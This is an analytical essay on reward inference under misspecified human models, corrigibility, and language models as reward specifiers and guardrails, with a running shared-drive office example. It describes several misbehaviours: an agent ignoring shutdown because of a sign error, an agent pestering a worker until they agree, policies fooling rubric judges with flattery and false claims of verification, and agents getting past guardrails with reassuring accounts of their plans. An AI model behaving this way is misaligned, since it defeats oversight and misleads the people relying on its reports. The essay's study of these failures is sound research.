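An agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask, but how unsure it is depends on its human model, which is its assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. If that model is wrong, new evidence can make the agent confident in the wrong objective.

Suppose the agent emails the worker a weekly list of folders that it might delete. The worker never opens these emails, so the lack of a reply is no evidence about whether the worker needs the folders. The agent's model of the worker leaves out this possibility. It assumes that a worker who is happy to lose the folders stays silent 90% of the time, and one who needs them stays silent 30% of the time. The agent therefore treats each silence as three times as likely under D (the agent may delete old folders) as under K (it must keep them), which triples its odds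 of D.

When the drive fills up, the agent can delete the folders, compress them, or show an on-screen question that the worker has to answer. The table gives the option with the highest expected value by the agent's own estimate, using the same payoffs as before.

| Silent weeks | Odds of D to K | Probability of D | Best option by the agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | ask |
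| 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.923 | ask |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 0.973 | ask |
| 3 | 108 to 1 | 0.991 | delete |

After three silences, the agent's probability of D is 108/109, just above the 103/104 threshold above which asking isn't worth the interruption. The agent values deleting at 8.99 and asking at 8.94. But the emails were unopened, so the silences provided no information. The probability of D should still be 0.8, which makes the expected value of deleting −12.

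Waiting longer would make this worse. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that when the hypotheses omit the truth, the posterior still concentrates near the hypothesis closest to it, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. For a worker who is always silent, it is ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 for D and ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 for K. The posterior therefore converges on D simply because D predicts silence better, whether or not the worker needs the folders. After ten weeks, the odds in favor of D are more than 200,000 to 1. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that this kind of convergence needs further assumptions, so it may fail with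 more complicated sets of hypotheses.

The agent would do much better if it assigned a 10% probability, under both D and K, to the worker never reading the emails. The odds of D would then peak at about 26 to 1 after four weeks and fall back towards 4 to 1, because continued silence would increasingly suggest that the worker isn't reading them. The agent would never become confident enough to stop asking. But this requires someone to anticipate the possibility, or to build a system that can identify it.

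### Which errors stop an agent from deferring?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. The robot has ten possible actions, each with ten features, and an action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person giving the orders knows the weights, and they sometimes give a bad order. The robot infers the weights from the orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

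With a correct model of the person, the best robot that infers its objective does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. It can outperform the obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, so its inferences need to be good. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and in the long run it still gained as much as possible from its autonomy.

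Extra features in the model give the agent more ways to see an order as reasonable. Suppose the model describes folders on the shared drive only by size and age, and the worker orders the agent to keep a large, old folder because it contains a contract. If every set of weights the model allows favors deleting large, old folders, the agent treats the order as a mistake. If the model also included whether a folder contains legal documents, the agent could make sense of the order.

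An error about how rational the person is can be harmless, depending on how the robot estimates the weights. If the robot chooses the weights that make the observed orders most probable, without using a prior, a wrong rationality level multiplies all the weights by the same number, which doesn't change the robot's choices. Averaging over the posterior is the best method when the model is right, but it is more sensitive to this error, because the assumed rationality affects how much the orders outweigh the prior.

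Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the weights inferred from each order alone would make that order the best action. If the model is complete, they nearly always should. If too many orders fail the test, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot that used this test did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

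The test can miss an error in how the agent represents actions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that confuses a better action with a worse one. For example, an office agent might record both "archive" and "delete" as "remove". After watching the worker archive ten folders, it has predicted "remove" correctly every time, so it passes the test and starts deleting folders.

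Carey's main example is a sign error. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the system gives each a probability of one half. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty system then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. The mistake and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result, more than all the other cases together can add.

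Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. The system is still uncertain about θ, but stopping isn't the better choice under either value. The earlier argument that an uncertain robot gains from deferring depends on the robot having the correct posterior, which this system doesn't have.

Programmers could force the system to stop on command. In Carey's example, the person can then recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it ignores the recommendation, for an average result of 0.9. This works until the system finds a route to its goal that bypasses the point where the person can stop it. A large reward for shutting down would remove the incentive to take that route, but a correctly working system would then shut down too. Programmers could instead make the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the system would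 have received by continuing. Carey shows that this fails if avoiding the command brings even a trivial benefit.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified module, and that the system should have no incentive to remove or bypass it even when its reward and prior are wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. His sign error is deliberately crude, and careful testing might catch it. It would be much harder to notice that the model lacks an explanation for a worker's silence, and that omission can also stop an agent from asking.

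An agent can also underestimate a correction because it assumes that the person is acting as though nobody were learning from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an action that is best under the person's true goal but ties for best under another goal. Seeing that action can't make such an agent certain of the true goal, even if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational. Suppose compressing is the best choice for a worker who needs the folders, while a worker who doesn't care is equally happy to compress or delete. Seeing the worker compress one folder only doubles the odds that they need the folders. If those odds were 1 to 4, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, although the worker may have compressed that folder to show the agent that it must keep them all.

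### Which errors can inverse reinforcement learning tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the human model are harmless with unlimited data. They assume the learner finds a reward that, under its human model, would produce exactly the behaviour it observes. They then ask whether this reward must have the same best policies as the person's true reward or, more strictly, must rank all policies in the same order. The results below are for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

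| What the learner gets wrong | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The degree of rationality, β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the best actions are still the most probable | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person discounts the future | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What the person's actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

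A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors at all.

The tolerance for a wrong β depends on having unlimited data and a free choice of reward. Under those conditions, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred payoffs. This is harmless for an agent that follows one inferred reward, but not for one that averages over several hypotheses, because of the scale problem. The earlier example used only a single compressed folder, which is why changing β from 0.1 to 1 could lower the probability of D from 0.59 to 0.01.

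The 2022 paper left open whether a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is not guaranteed. The reason is potential shaping, in which a bonus for entering a situation is taken back on leaving. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts for 99% of its value. It can't exclude a reward that adds 99,000 units when the drive becomes empty and subtracts 100,000 one step later, because at that rate the two cancel exactly. At a rate of 0.98, the subtraction counts for only 98,000, so emptying the drive brings an extra 1,000 units. Scaling up both amounts scales up this difference in proportion, so it can be enormous however close the two rates are. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small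 errors about the effects of actions.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter as well. With β = 1, someone who prefers deleting to compressing by 0.01 units deletes 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers compressing by the same amount deletes 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. A person who barely cares loses little from such a mistake, but the agent can't tell how much the person cares unless it already knows β.

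Other researchers are more optimistic. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct tiny biases that ruin the inference, but they argue that such cases are unlikely in practice. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2 / c) × D_KL.

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The main assumption is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. If the assumed discount rate is slightly wrong, the bound on the error is small too, which seems to be the opposite of Skalse and Abate's result.

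The two results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the giant bonuses that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues also tested their prediction with demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the assumed human model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell. This result is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, and an office worker's wishes are harder to describe with a single number.

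Limiting the agent to D and K rules out giant bonuses, which may make the optimistic result seem more relevant to the shared drive, but it also makes the agent's hypotheses more likely to omit the truth. Skalse and Abate note the same difficulty with restricting the set of rewards to avoid their negative results, because the set must still contain the true reward.

The kind of mistake the learner expects people to make also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they never consider a distant one. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

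A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this error, and Skalse and Abate report that it can be catastrophic. For instance, if the worker's account doesn't allow deletions, a record of compressed folders is no evidence for K.

### Optimising an imperfect estimate

A small error in an inferred objective may do little harm until an agent optimises that objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world in which a person cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by moving resources from that attribute to one in its objective.

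In one example, the designer of a recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The total value to the designer rises at first, because the system is improving things that matter, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes. A developer who stopped testing early could mistake the initial improvement for success.

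Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if, roughly, extreme amounts of some attributes can't make up for extreme shortages of others, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Pursuing any fixed objective that leaves something out then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. They show that the person can still benefit, at least in theory, by changing the objective at regular intervals as the state of the world changes.

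A posterior protects against this only if some of its hypotheses include the missing attribute. Suppose the agent is unsure how much the worker values free space and old documents, but no hypothesis includes the programs that read those documents. The programs then have zero value under every hypothesis, so they also have zero value on average. A worst-case rule doesn't help either, because breaking the programs loses no value under any hypothesis.

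Inferred objectives can also go wrong by rewarding the means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world with an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. Only the terminal goal has a large value, M, and after reaching it the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a round trip takes 1,000 steps, reaching the terminal goal earns about M/1,000 per step. But if the inferred reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent earns much more by staying there, so it never achieves what the person wanted.

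For the office agent, free space is the instrumental goal and Friday's video upload is the terminal one. An agent that learned to value free space for its own sake might keep the drive empty by blocking the upload. This mistake is easy to make because an observer sees the worker clear space far more often than they see the reason for it. The paper's theorem proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can have severe consequences in its example, but it doesn't measure how often trained reward models make the mistake or how much harm results.

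### Training the policy and the guardrail together

Bengio's proposed agent, in which one network supplies both the policy and the guardrail, would also have to cope with this kind of optimisation. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he concedes that the fully adversarial case is hopeless, because someone can always find a way round an imperfect guardrail. But he argues that developers who train both parts can avoid creating that situation by not optimising the policy too hard where the guardrail is uncertain. The system would also reject a proposed action when the network estimated that its own answer was unreliable.

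This is a sensible precaution against errors that are detectable by the network. But the agent in the silence example has a wrong posterior, and a network could approximate that posterior almost perfectly. If the uncertainty estimate covers only the network's approximation error, the range around 0.991 would be narrow and the system would delete the folders. A predictor trained on a great deal of human writing would probably have learned that people ignore emails, so it might avoid this mistake. It could still make mistakes about people that its training data don't reveal.

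Bengio says that the mathematical guarantee doesn't formally require the uncertainty estimates. He claims that the agent is exponentially unlikely to achieve, of its own accord, a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialised network could achieve only with incredible luck. As with the predictor, he argues that training starts from a harmless network and pushes it away from such goals. Deleting a folder takes a single command, so the guarantee may well not cover an ordinary accident on the shared drive.

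The extension to agents still needs a proof that other researchers can check. Bengio expects early systems probably won't meet all the mathematical conditions. The proposal depends on joint training preventing the policy from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, so the small-scale experiments he proposes would have to test whether it does.

### Can an agent steer its own evidence?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process *riggable* if an agent that learns while acting can push the process towards a reward function the agent prefers. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward it learns depends only on the environment, not on the agent's actions.

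Suppose the office agent treats the worker's latest answer as its objective. The worker would refuse deletion if asked once but would eventually give in to repeated requests, which would lower the score by 2 units for the worker's time. If the agent accepts the refusal, it compresses the folders and scores 4. If it keeps asking until the worker agrees, it deletes the folders and scores 10 − 2 = 8, so it keeps asking. Deleting the folders without asking would have scored 2 units higher under both D and K, the rewards the agent was considering. The agent still chooses the worse plan because its choice of plan also determines which reward it uses to calculate the score.

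A Bayesian agent with a correct human model would avoid this, because it would expect the worker to give in after enough requests and would treat the yes as weak evidence. More generally, if the agent uses the same probabilities to predict an answer and to interpret it, the average of its possible posteriors equals its current probability, so it can't expect any question to make D more probable. The earlier leading-question example broke this rule because the agent and the predictor used different probabilities. The average probability of D rose from 0.80 to 0.98, which the agent could exploit.

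An agent with a wrong model of the human can also mislead itself even when it has no incentive to. The weekly emails raise the agent's probability of D to 0.991, even though it expected them to produce honest evidence. Removing the incentive to rig the process would therefore not correct the mistake.

Fixing the posterior before the agent starts work prevents rigging during the task, because nothing the agent does can then change its objective. But if the developer computed the posterior from records that already contained the three silences, the agent deletes the folders even if the worker now clearly objects. The protection ends when developers use records of the agent's work to compute the next posterior. Fixing the posterior also doesn't stop an agent from changing what the worker wants.

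*Pitfalls* proposes a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The objective becomes what the process would have learned if the agent had followed some default course of action, such as asking once and leaving the worker alone. The agent can still look for evidence of what the worker would have answered, but it can't change that answer by repeating the question. The agent needs a human model to estimate how the worker would have replied in circumstances that never occurred.

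## Can language models interpret intent well enough to specify rewards?

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about what people want and how they ask for it, so they may already represent much of what a hand-built model of humans leaves out. They could help set an agent's objective in at least four ways: scoring the agent's behaviour against a description of the goal, writing a reward function as code, supplying probabilities for a Bayesian calculation, or questioning the user.

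### Scoring behaviour against a description

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in place of a reward function. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's description or examples of what they wanted, a record of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether that behaviour met the user's objective. A short program converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on these rewards.

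"Reward Design with Language Models" tested GPT-3 as a substitute for a hand-written reward function in a game about accepting or rejecting a split of money, some simple two-player games, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. The trained agents did what the user wanted 90%, 88% and 80% of the time, respectively, while agents trained on the true reward did so 100%, 100% and 84% of the time. In the money-splitting game, GPT-3 needed only one example of good or bad behaviour if a short explanation came with it. Without the explanation, the accuracy of its judgements dropped by 32% on average.

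The "user" in these tests was an exact rule the researchers wrote, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money. This let them check the rewards, but it meant that nothing about the objective was vague or unstated. They also ran a pilot with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. The participants rated the resulting agent's match to their style at 3.7 out of 5, against 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite labels. The examples clearly had an effect, but an agent trained on the opposite labels is a weak baseline.

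A yes-or-no reward also discards the model's uncertainty. Suppose the office agent deletes the old folders and the scorer has to decide whether the worker wanted that. The agent gets the same reward whether the scorer gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, which repeats the mistake of acting on the most probable intention. Kwon and colleagues suggest using the probabilities of the model's words as a graded reward. That would help, but like a probability threshold, it would ignore how much the worker loses if they didn't want the folders deleted.

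### Writing the reward as code

People usually describe the outcome they want from a robot, such as standing up, and not the force to apply at each joint. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, therefore had GPT-4 translate instructions into rewards instead of motor commands. In the first step, the model expands the instruction into a fuller description of the motion by completing a template. In the second, it writes code that sets the numbers in a reward of the form

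R = −Σ wᵢ × n(rᵢ).

Each rᵢ measures the distance from some target, such as the robot's actual height minus the desired height. The function n turns that distance into a penalty, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. A planner then searches for the movements that maximize R. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a robotic hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the model could only combine ready-made skills.

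The same two steps could turn the office worker's request into a reward. With invented outputs:

- *Instruction:* "free up space on the shared drive"
- *Description:* at least 200 gigabytes should be free, and files that the office needs should stay.
- *Reward:* −1 for each gigabyte short of 200, and −50 for each deleted file that someone opened in the past year.

Deleting the old folders frees 200 gigabytes and removes no recently opened file, so it scores 0. Compressing them frees 80 gigabytes and scores −120, so the agent deletes the folders, which contain the only copy of the signed contract.

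The worker never said to keep the files the office needs, but the model inferred this condition and wrote it into the description. The condition was lost in the second step because the drive records when someone last opened a file, not whether anybody needs it. A better reading of the request would not have prevented this. The code also turned a guess about how much space the worker needs into a fixed target of 200 gigabytes.

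*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) chooses the terms of a reward by trial and error. GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and keeps the best. It then gives GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, which GPT-4 uses to write 16 improved versions. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

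Eureka finds the best reward in each round by scoring the finished behaviour with a *fitness function* that the task designers supplied. It therefore finds better ways to teach a goal that somebody has already specified. An office agent would need a fitness function that measured whether the worker got what they wanted, and specifying that function is the original problem.

Even for robots, the fitness function can miss something people want. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to run using a person's verbal descriptions of what was wrong with each attempt instead of a fitness function. This humanoid ran a little slower but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the one trained on Eureka's best original reward.

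### Later work on generated rewards

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) makes the optimistic case, claiming that a sentence such as "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" is more expressive than any function that outputs a single number. That may be true, but a planner still has to rank the options, and "efficiently" could mean using the least time or the least energy.

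Language models still appear to be unreliable at translating intent into rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined generated rewards for 20 tasks that require dexterous handling of objects, and found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave the agent no useful signal and 10.4% gave high scores to agents that failed the task. The figures for URDP, another system that generates rewards, were 12.6% and 4.7%. Developers may miss the second fault because the agent scores well, whereas they will quickly notice an agent that learns nothing. The paper proposes a competing method, so other researchers should check the comparison.

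Breaking a task into stages can help. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results for CurricuLLM, which lists subtasks in order and writes a reward for each. A simulated humanoid trained this way missed its target speed by 0.46 metres per second, compared with 1.13 for a single generated reward and 0.41 for a human-designed reward. However, the target speed was specified exactly, so the improvement was in teaching the skill rather than in working out what someone wanted.

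Language models may also be better at comparing outcomes than at writing reward formulas. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a model reads a description of the objective and labels which outcomes fit it better, and the method builds a reward from those labels. In nearly all settings, these rewards matched the true one better than rewards the model wrote directly. However, the method needed many more queries and did worse in one traffic simulation. The researchers also based their descriptions on the true reward, so they were probably more complete than a hurried request from an office worker.

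An agent can also ignore a condition that the user has stated clearly. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes experiments by Fu and colleagues, who trained language models with rewards for better reasoning. The models got better at solving problems but worse at following the constraints in users' requests. *The Policy Cliff* attributes this to rewarding only correctness, and proposes adding a small reward for following instructions. Among policies that solve the problem equally well, this would favour those that also follow the user's constraints.

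### Supplying the likelihoods

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, give the language model a narrower job. Their assistant, CLIPS, assigns a probability to each of a person's possible goals. Its human model supposes that the person makes a plan for both of them, follows it fairly rationally, and may mention a few of the planned actions. The language model supplies only the probability that someone who wants to convey a command c would use the words u. The assistant adds this up over all the commands that the person might have had in mind:

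P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | plan).

CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine the person's words with their movements. The main test used puzzles in which a person needs keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the assistant has to work out which one would help. Across 30 puzzles, the probabilities CLIPS gave to the goals correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 100 people. The correlation was 0.74 when CLIPS used only the person's words and 0.15 when it used only their movements.

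GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 0.10 when it had to infer the goal by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may have struggled with the spatial reasoning and planning, so the result is weak evidence about its grasp of language. The model is also old, and newer ones may do much better. The experiment is better evidence that a modest language model can contribute to good inferences when another program handles the planning.

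In the shared drive example, a language model's estimates could replace the invented likelihoods of 40% and 10%. The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, perhaps four in ten million if D is true (the agent may delete old folders) and one in ten million if K is true (it must keep them). Only the ratio matters, so with equal priors the probability of D is still 0.8.

But small errors in these likelihoods multiply. Suppose the model makes every word 10% too probable under D relative to K. Over the seven words of "free up space on the shared drive", the odds of D roughly double and its probability rises to 0.89. Over a 30-word message with the same correct ratio of 4 to 1, the odds grow by a factor of 17 and the probability reaches 0.986. An agent that couldn't ask would then delete the folders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not further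 trained as assistants, because their probabilities were more spread out.

CLIPS also does not treat the assistant's own actions as evidence about the person's goal, which is an easy mistake to make when the assistant takes part in the task. An assistant that made this mistake might infer, because it had not moved yet, that the person wanted something that required no help. Similarly, an office agent should not become more confident in K just because it hasn't deleted anything.

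The approach needs a list of possible goals, and CLIPS checks every combination of goal, plan and command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible when there are too many combinations. CLIPS also chooses the action with the lowest expected cost without evaluating whether asking a question would help.

### Questioning the user

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 asked people about their preferences. Some of the 388 participants spent five minutes answering its questions, while others labelled examples or wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions in new cases about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

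GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every subject, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral subject. The researchers found no sign that talking to the model had changed people's preferences, but five minutes of questions about articles is a weak test of this.

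For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", which an agent following the written rule would have rejected. The office worker who has never thought about the contract would likewise fail to mention it. A question could bring it up, but only if the model asks about files that exist in a single copy.

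Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the people answering questions. Models given descriptions of imaginary users simulated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions, so developers can't rely on simulated users to test a model that asks questions where people's values matter most. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to ask questions, so their results don't show whether an agent would choose to ask them in the middle of a task.

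### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if the statements it assigns a probability of 80% turn out to be true 80% of the time. If it gives D a probability of 0.8 for each of 100 requests, about 80 of the workers who made them should be happy to lose their folders. Calibration matters because an agent compares these probabilities with thresholds. On the shared drive, an agent that can't ask will delete the folders if the probability of D is above 0.945.

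The correlation of 0.93 between CLIPS and human judgements doesn't measure calibration. Suppose people assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to one interpretation of each of three requests, while a system assigns 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The correlation is 1, but an agent using the system's probabilities would delete the folders in two of the three cases, and one using the people's would delete none.

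Another common measure is the average probability that a system gives to the correct answer. CLIPS gave the person's true goal 0.74 on average, compared with 0.67 for the human participants, and Li and colleagues score their predictions in a similar way. This measure rewards overconfidence. If D is true 80% of the time, a system that always reports 0.8 gets an average score of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

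while one that always reports certainty gets 0.80. CLIPS's higher score therefore doesn't show that it judged its own uncertainty better than people did.

A good system should remain uncertain when a request is ambiguous. In one puzzle, the person asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one, which leaves three gems as plausible goals. CLIPS spreads its probability over those three and fetches the key that would help. In another, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors. CLIPS chooses the one that gives access to both gems the person might want. In both cases, its choices resembled those of the human participants. This is the best sign here that a system can handle ambiguity as people do, but the world was tiny and the researchers had listed every goal.

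How researchers ask a language model for its opinion also affects the answer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, it sometimes gave the same answer to every test case, so they asked for a probability instead. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) had models rate, from 0 to 10, how likely a speaker was to make each of several statements, and converted the ratings into probabilities. When the speaker's evidence and belief left only one sensible thing to say, the wrong statements could still get a probability as high as 4% to 15%, depending on the model. This may be because models tend to give a 1 to statements that deserve a 0.

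An error of this size can weaken even a plain instruction. Suppose the worker writes "don't delete any of the old folders". Someone for whom D is true would write this perhaps once in a thousand times, and someone for whom K is true would write it half the time. The probability of D should then fall from 0.8 to 0.008. If the model puts the one in a thousand at 10%, the probability falls only to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44,

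and the agent asks the worker about the folders again. *Assertion and Belief* corrects for this by treating a statement as possible only if its rating is clearly above the level that wrong statements receive in the obvious cases.

None of these experiments directly tests calibration on ambiguous requests. Researchers could test it by privately assigning people goals, as suggested earlier for testing probes, and collecting the requests they write. They could then group the model's interpretations by the probability it gave them and count how often those in each group matched the assigned goal. They should also have other people interpret the same requests, because a model could match human readers closely and be wrong whenever they are.

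### Continuing a text and estimating what someone meant

A base language model estimates how likely words are to come next. Even if it does this perfectly, that probability can differ greatly from the probability that the words are true.

Suppose 80% of workers who ask for more space don't mind losing old folders and 20% need them. People rarely write down that they don't mind something, so say that workers mention this 1% of the time when it is true. They mention that they need the folders 10% of the time when that is true. After a request for space, the model should give

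- "I don't need the old folders" a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
- "I need the old folders" a probability of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020.

A developer who compares only these two numbers would calculate K's probability as 0.020 / 0.028, or 71%, but the correct figure is 20%. The model's two numbers are still accurate, because people do write the second sentence more often.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separates the two quantities in this way. It treats the probability of a continuation as an observation, and the probability of the meaning as a posterior that depends on a stated prior and likelihood. A calibration sample makes it possible to estimate the posterior from the observation. In the example, dividing each probability by how often people mention the fact recovers 0.8 and 0.2. If the sample came from an office where people complain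 more, the correction would be wrong.

Asking a language model for the probability doesn't fully avoid the problem. An answer of "80%" is also text the model generates, and training may have taught it what a helpful answer looks like more than how often such answers are right. CLIPS is less exposed to this problem because it uses the language model only to estimate what a person would say, which is what base models learn to predict. It calculates what the person meant separately, using a human model that developers can inspect.

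### Judges and rubrics as rewards

Scoring by language model is no longer limited to small games. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes it as standard in training language models for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Usually, a second language model, the *judge*, scores each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a response for matching a known correct answer is a special case, equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion.

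Rubrics can capture more of what a person wants than a check of the final answer can. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is correct. It also reports that one project got better results by combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones than by using either alone. Developers can also read a rubric and could notice, for example, that no criterion covers files that exist in only one copy.

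The policy in training can exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The judge's bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery, and responses that contain claims about their own quality. Suppose an honest report on the shared drive lists three doubtful deletions. Its true quality is 7, and the judge has no bias in its favour. A more polished report omits the deletions and includes a claim that every file was verified. Its true quality is 5, but the bias adds 3, so the judge scores it 8 and prefers it to the honest report. Averaging over many reports would remove random noise but not this bias, which favours the polished report every time.

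*Rubric Dropout* trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade their responses to different questions. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models fooled the judge with long evaluations of their own answers. Training on human approval has the same weakness, except that the policy learns to satisfy people instead of another model.

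*Rubric Dropout* addresses this by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in fooling any one of them. Leaving out 30–50% worked best. At a rate of 40%, a false claim of verification that satisfies one criterion earns nothing from it in two steps out of five, which weakens the incentive to make the claim but doesn't remove it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and could be combined with methods like *Rubric Dropout*.

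Repairing the rubric is the more relevant remedy for unstated conditions. If no criterion mentions the contract, selecting among the criteria won't protect it, just as a posterior can't protect something that none of its hypotheses include. A rubric also fixes one interpretation of the request for all of training. If its author was unsure whether the worker wanted the old folders kept, the weights don't preserve that doubt unless the rubric rewards asking.

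### Language models as temporary guardrails

Guardrails are a more realistic use for today's language models than rewards, because a guardrail needs a less complete account of what people want. A guardrail that developers want to deploy soon also has to start from an existing model. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues allows for such interim measures. Because nobody knows when dangerous agents will arrive, they propose working on quick solutions and on safer, more ambitious ones at the same time, so that the best protection developed so far is always available.

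Bengio and colleagues want the eventual guardrail to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. A model that has learned to continue human text has learned how people mislead each other as well as how they explain themselves, and Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which leading AI systems behaved deceptively. They also cite experimental evidence that current systems become more prone to deception and misalignment with more computing power. If they are right, a language-model guardrail could become less trustworthy as the agents it checks become more capable. More computing power should bring a Scientist AI closer to the correct probabilities, because its training objective has a single best solution, but this claim is still theoretical.

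A more immediate weakness of a language-model guardrail for the office agent is that it may read the agent's own account of its plans. An agent that has learned to win a judge's approval with reassuring descriptions can get past a guardrail in the same way. The surrounding code should supply the information instead, as with the predictor's records, including which files have a backup.

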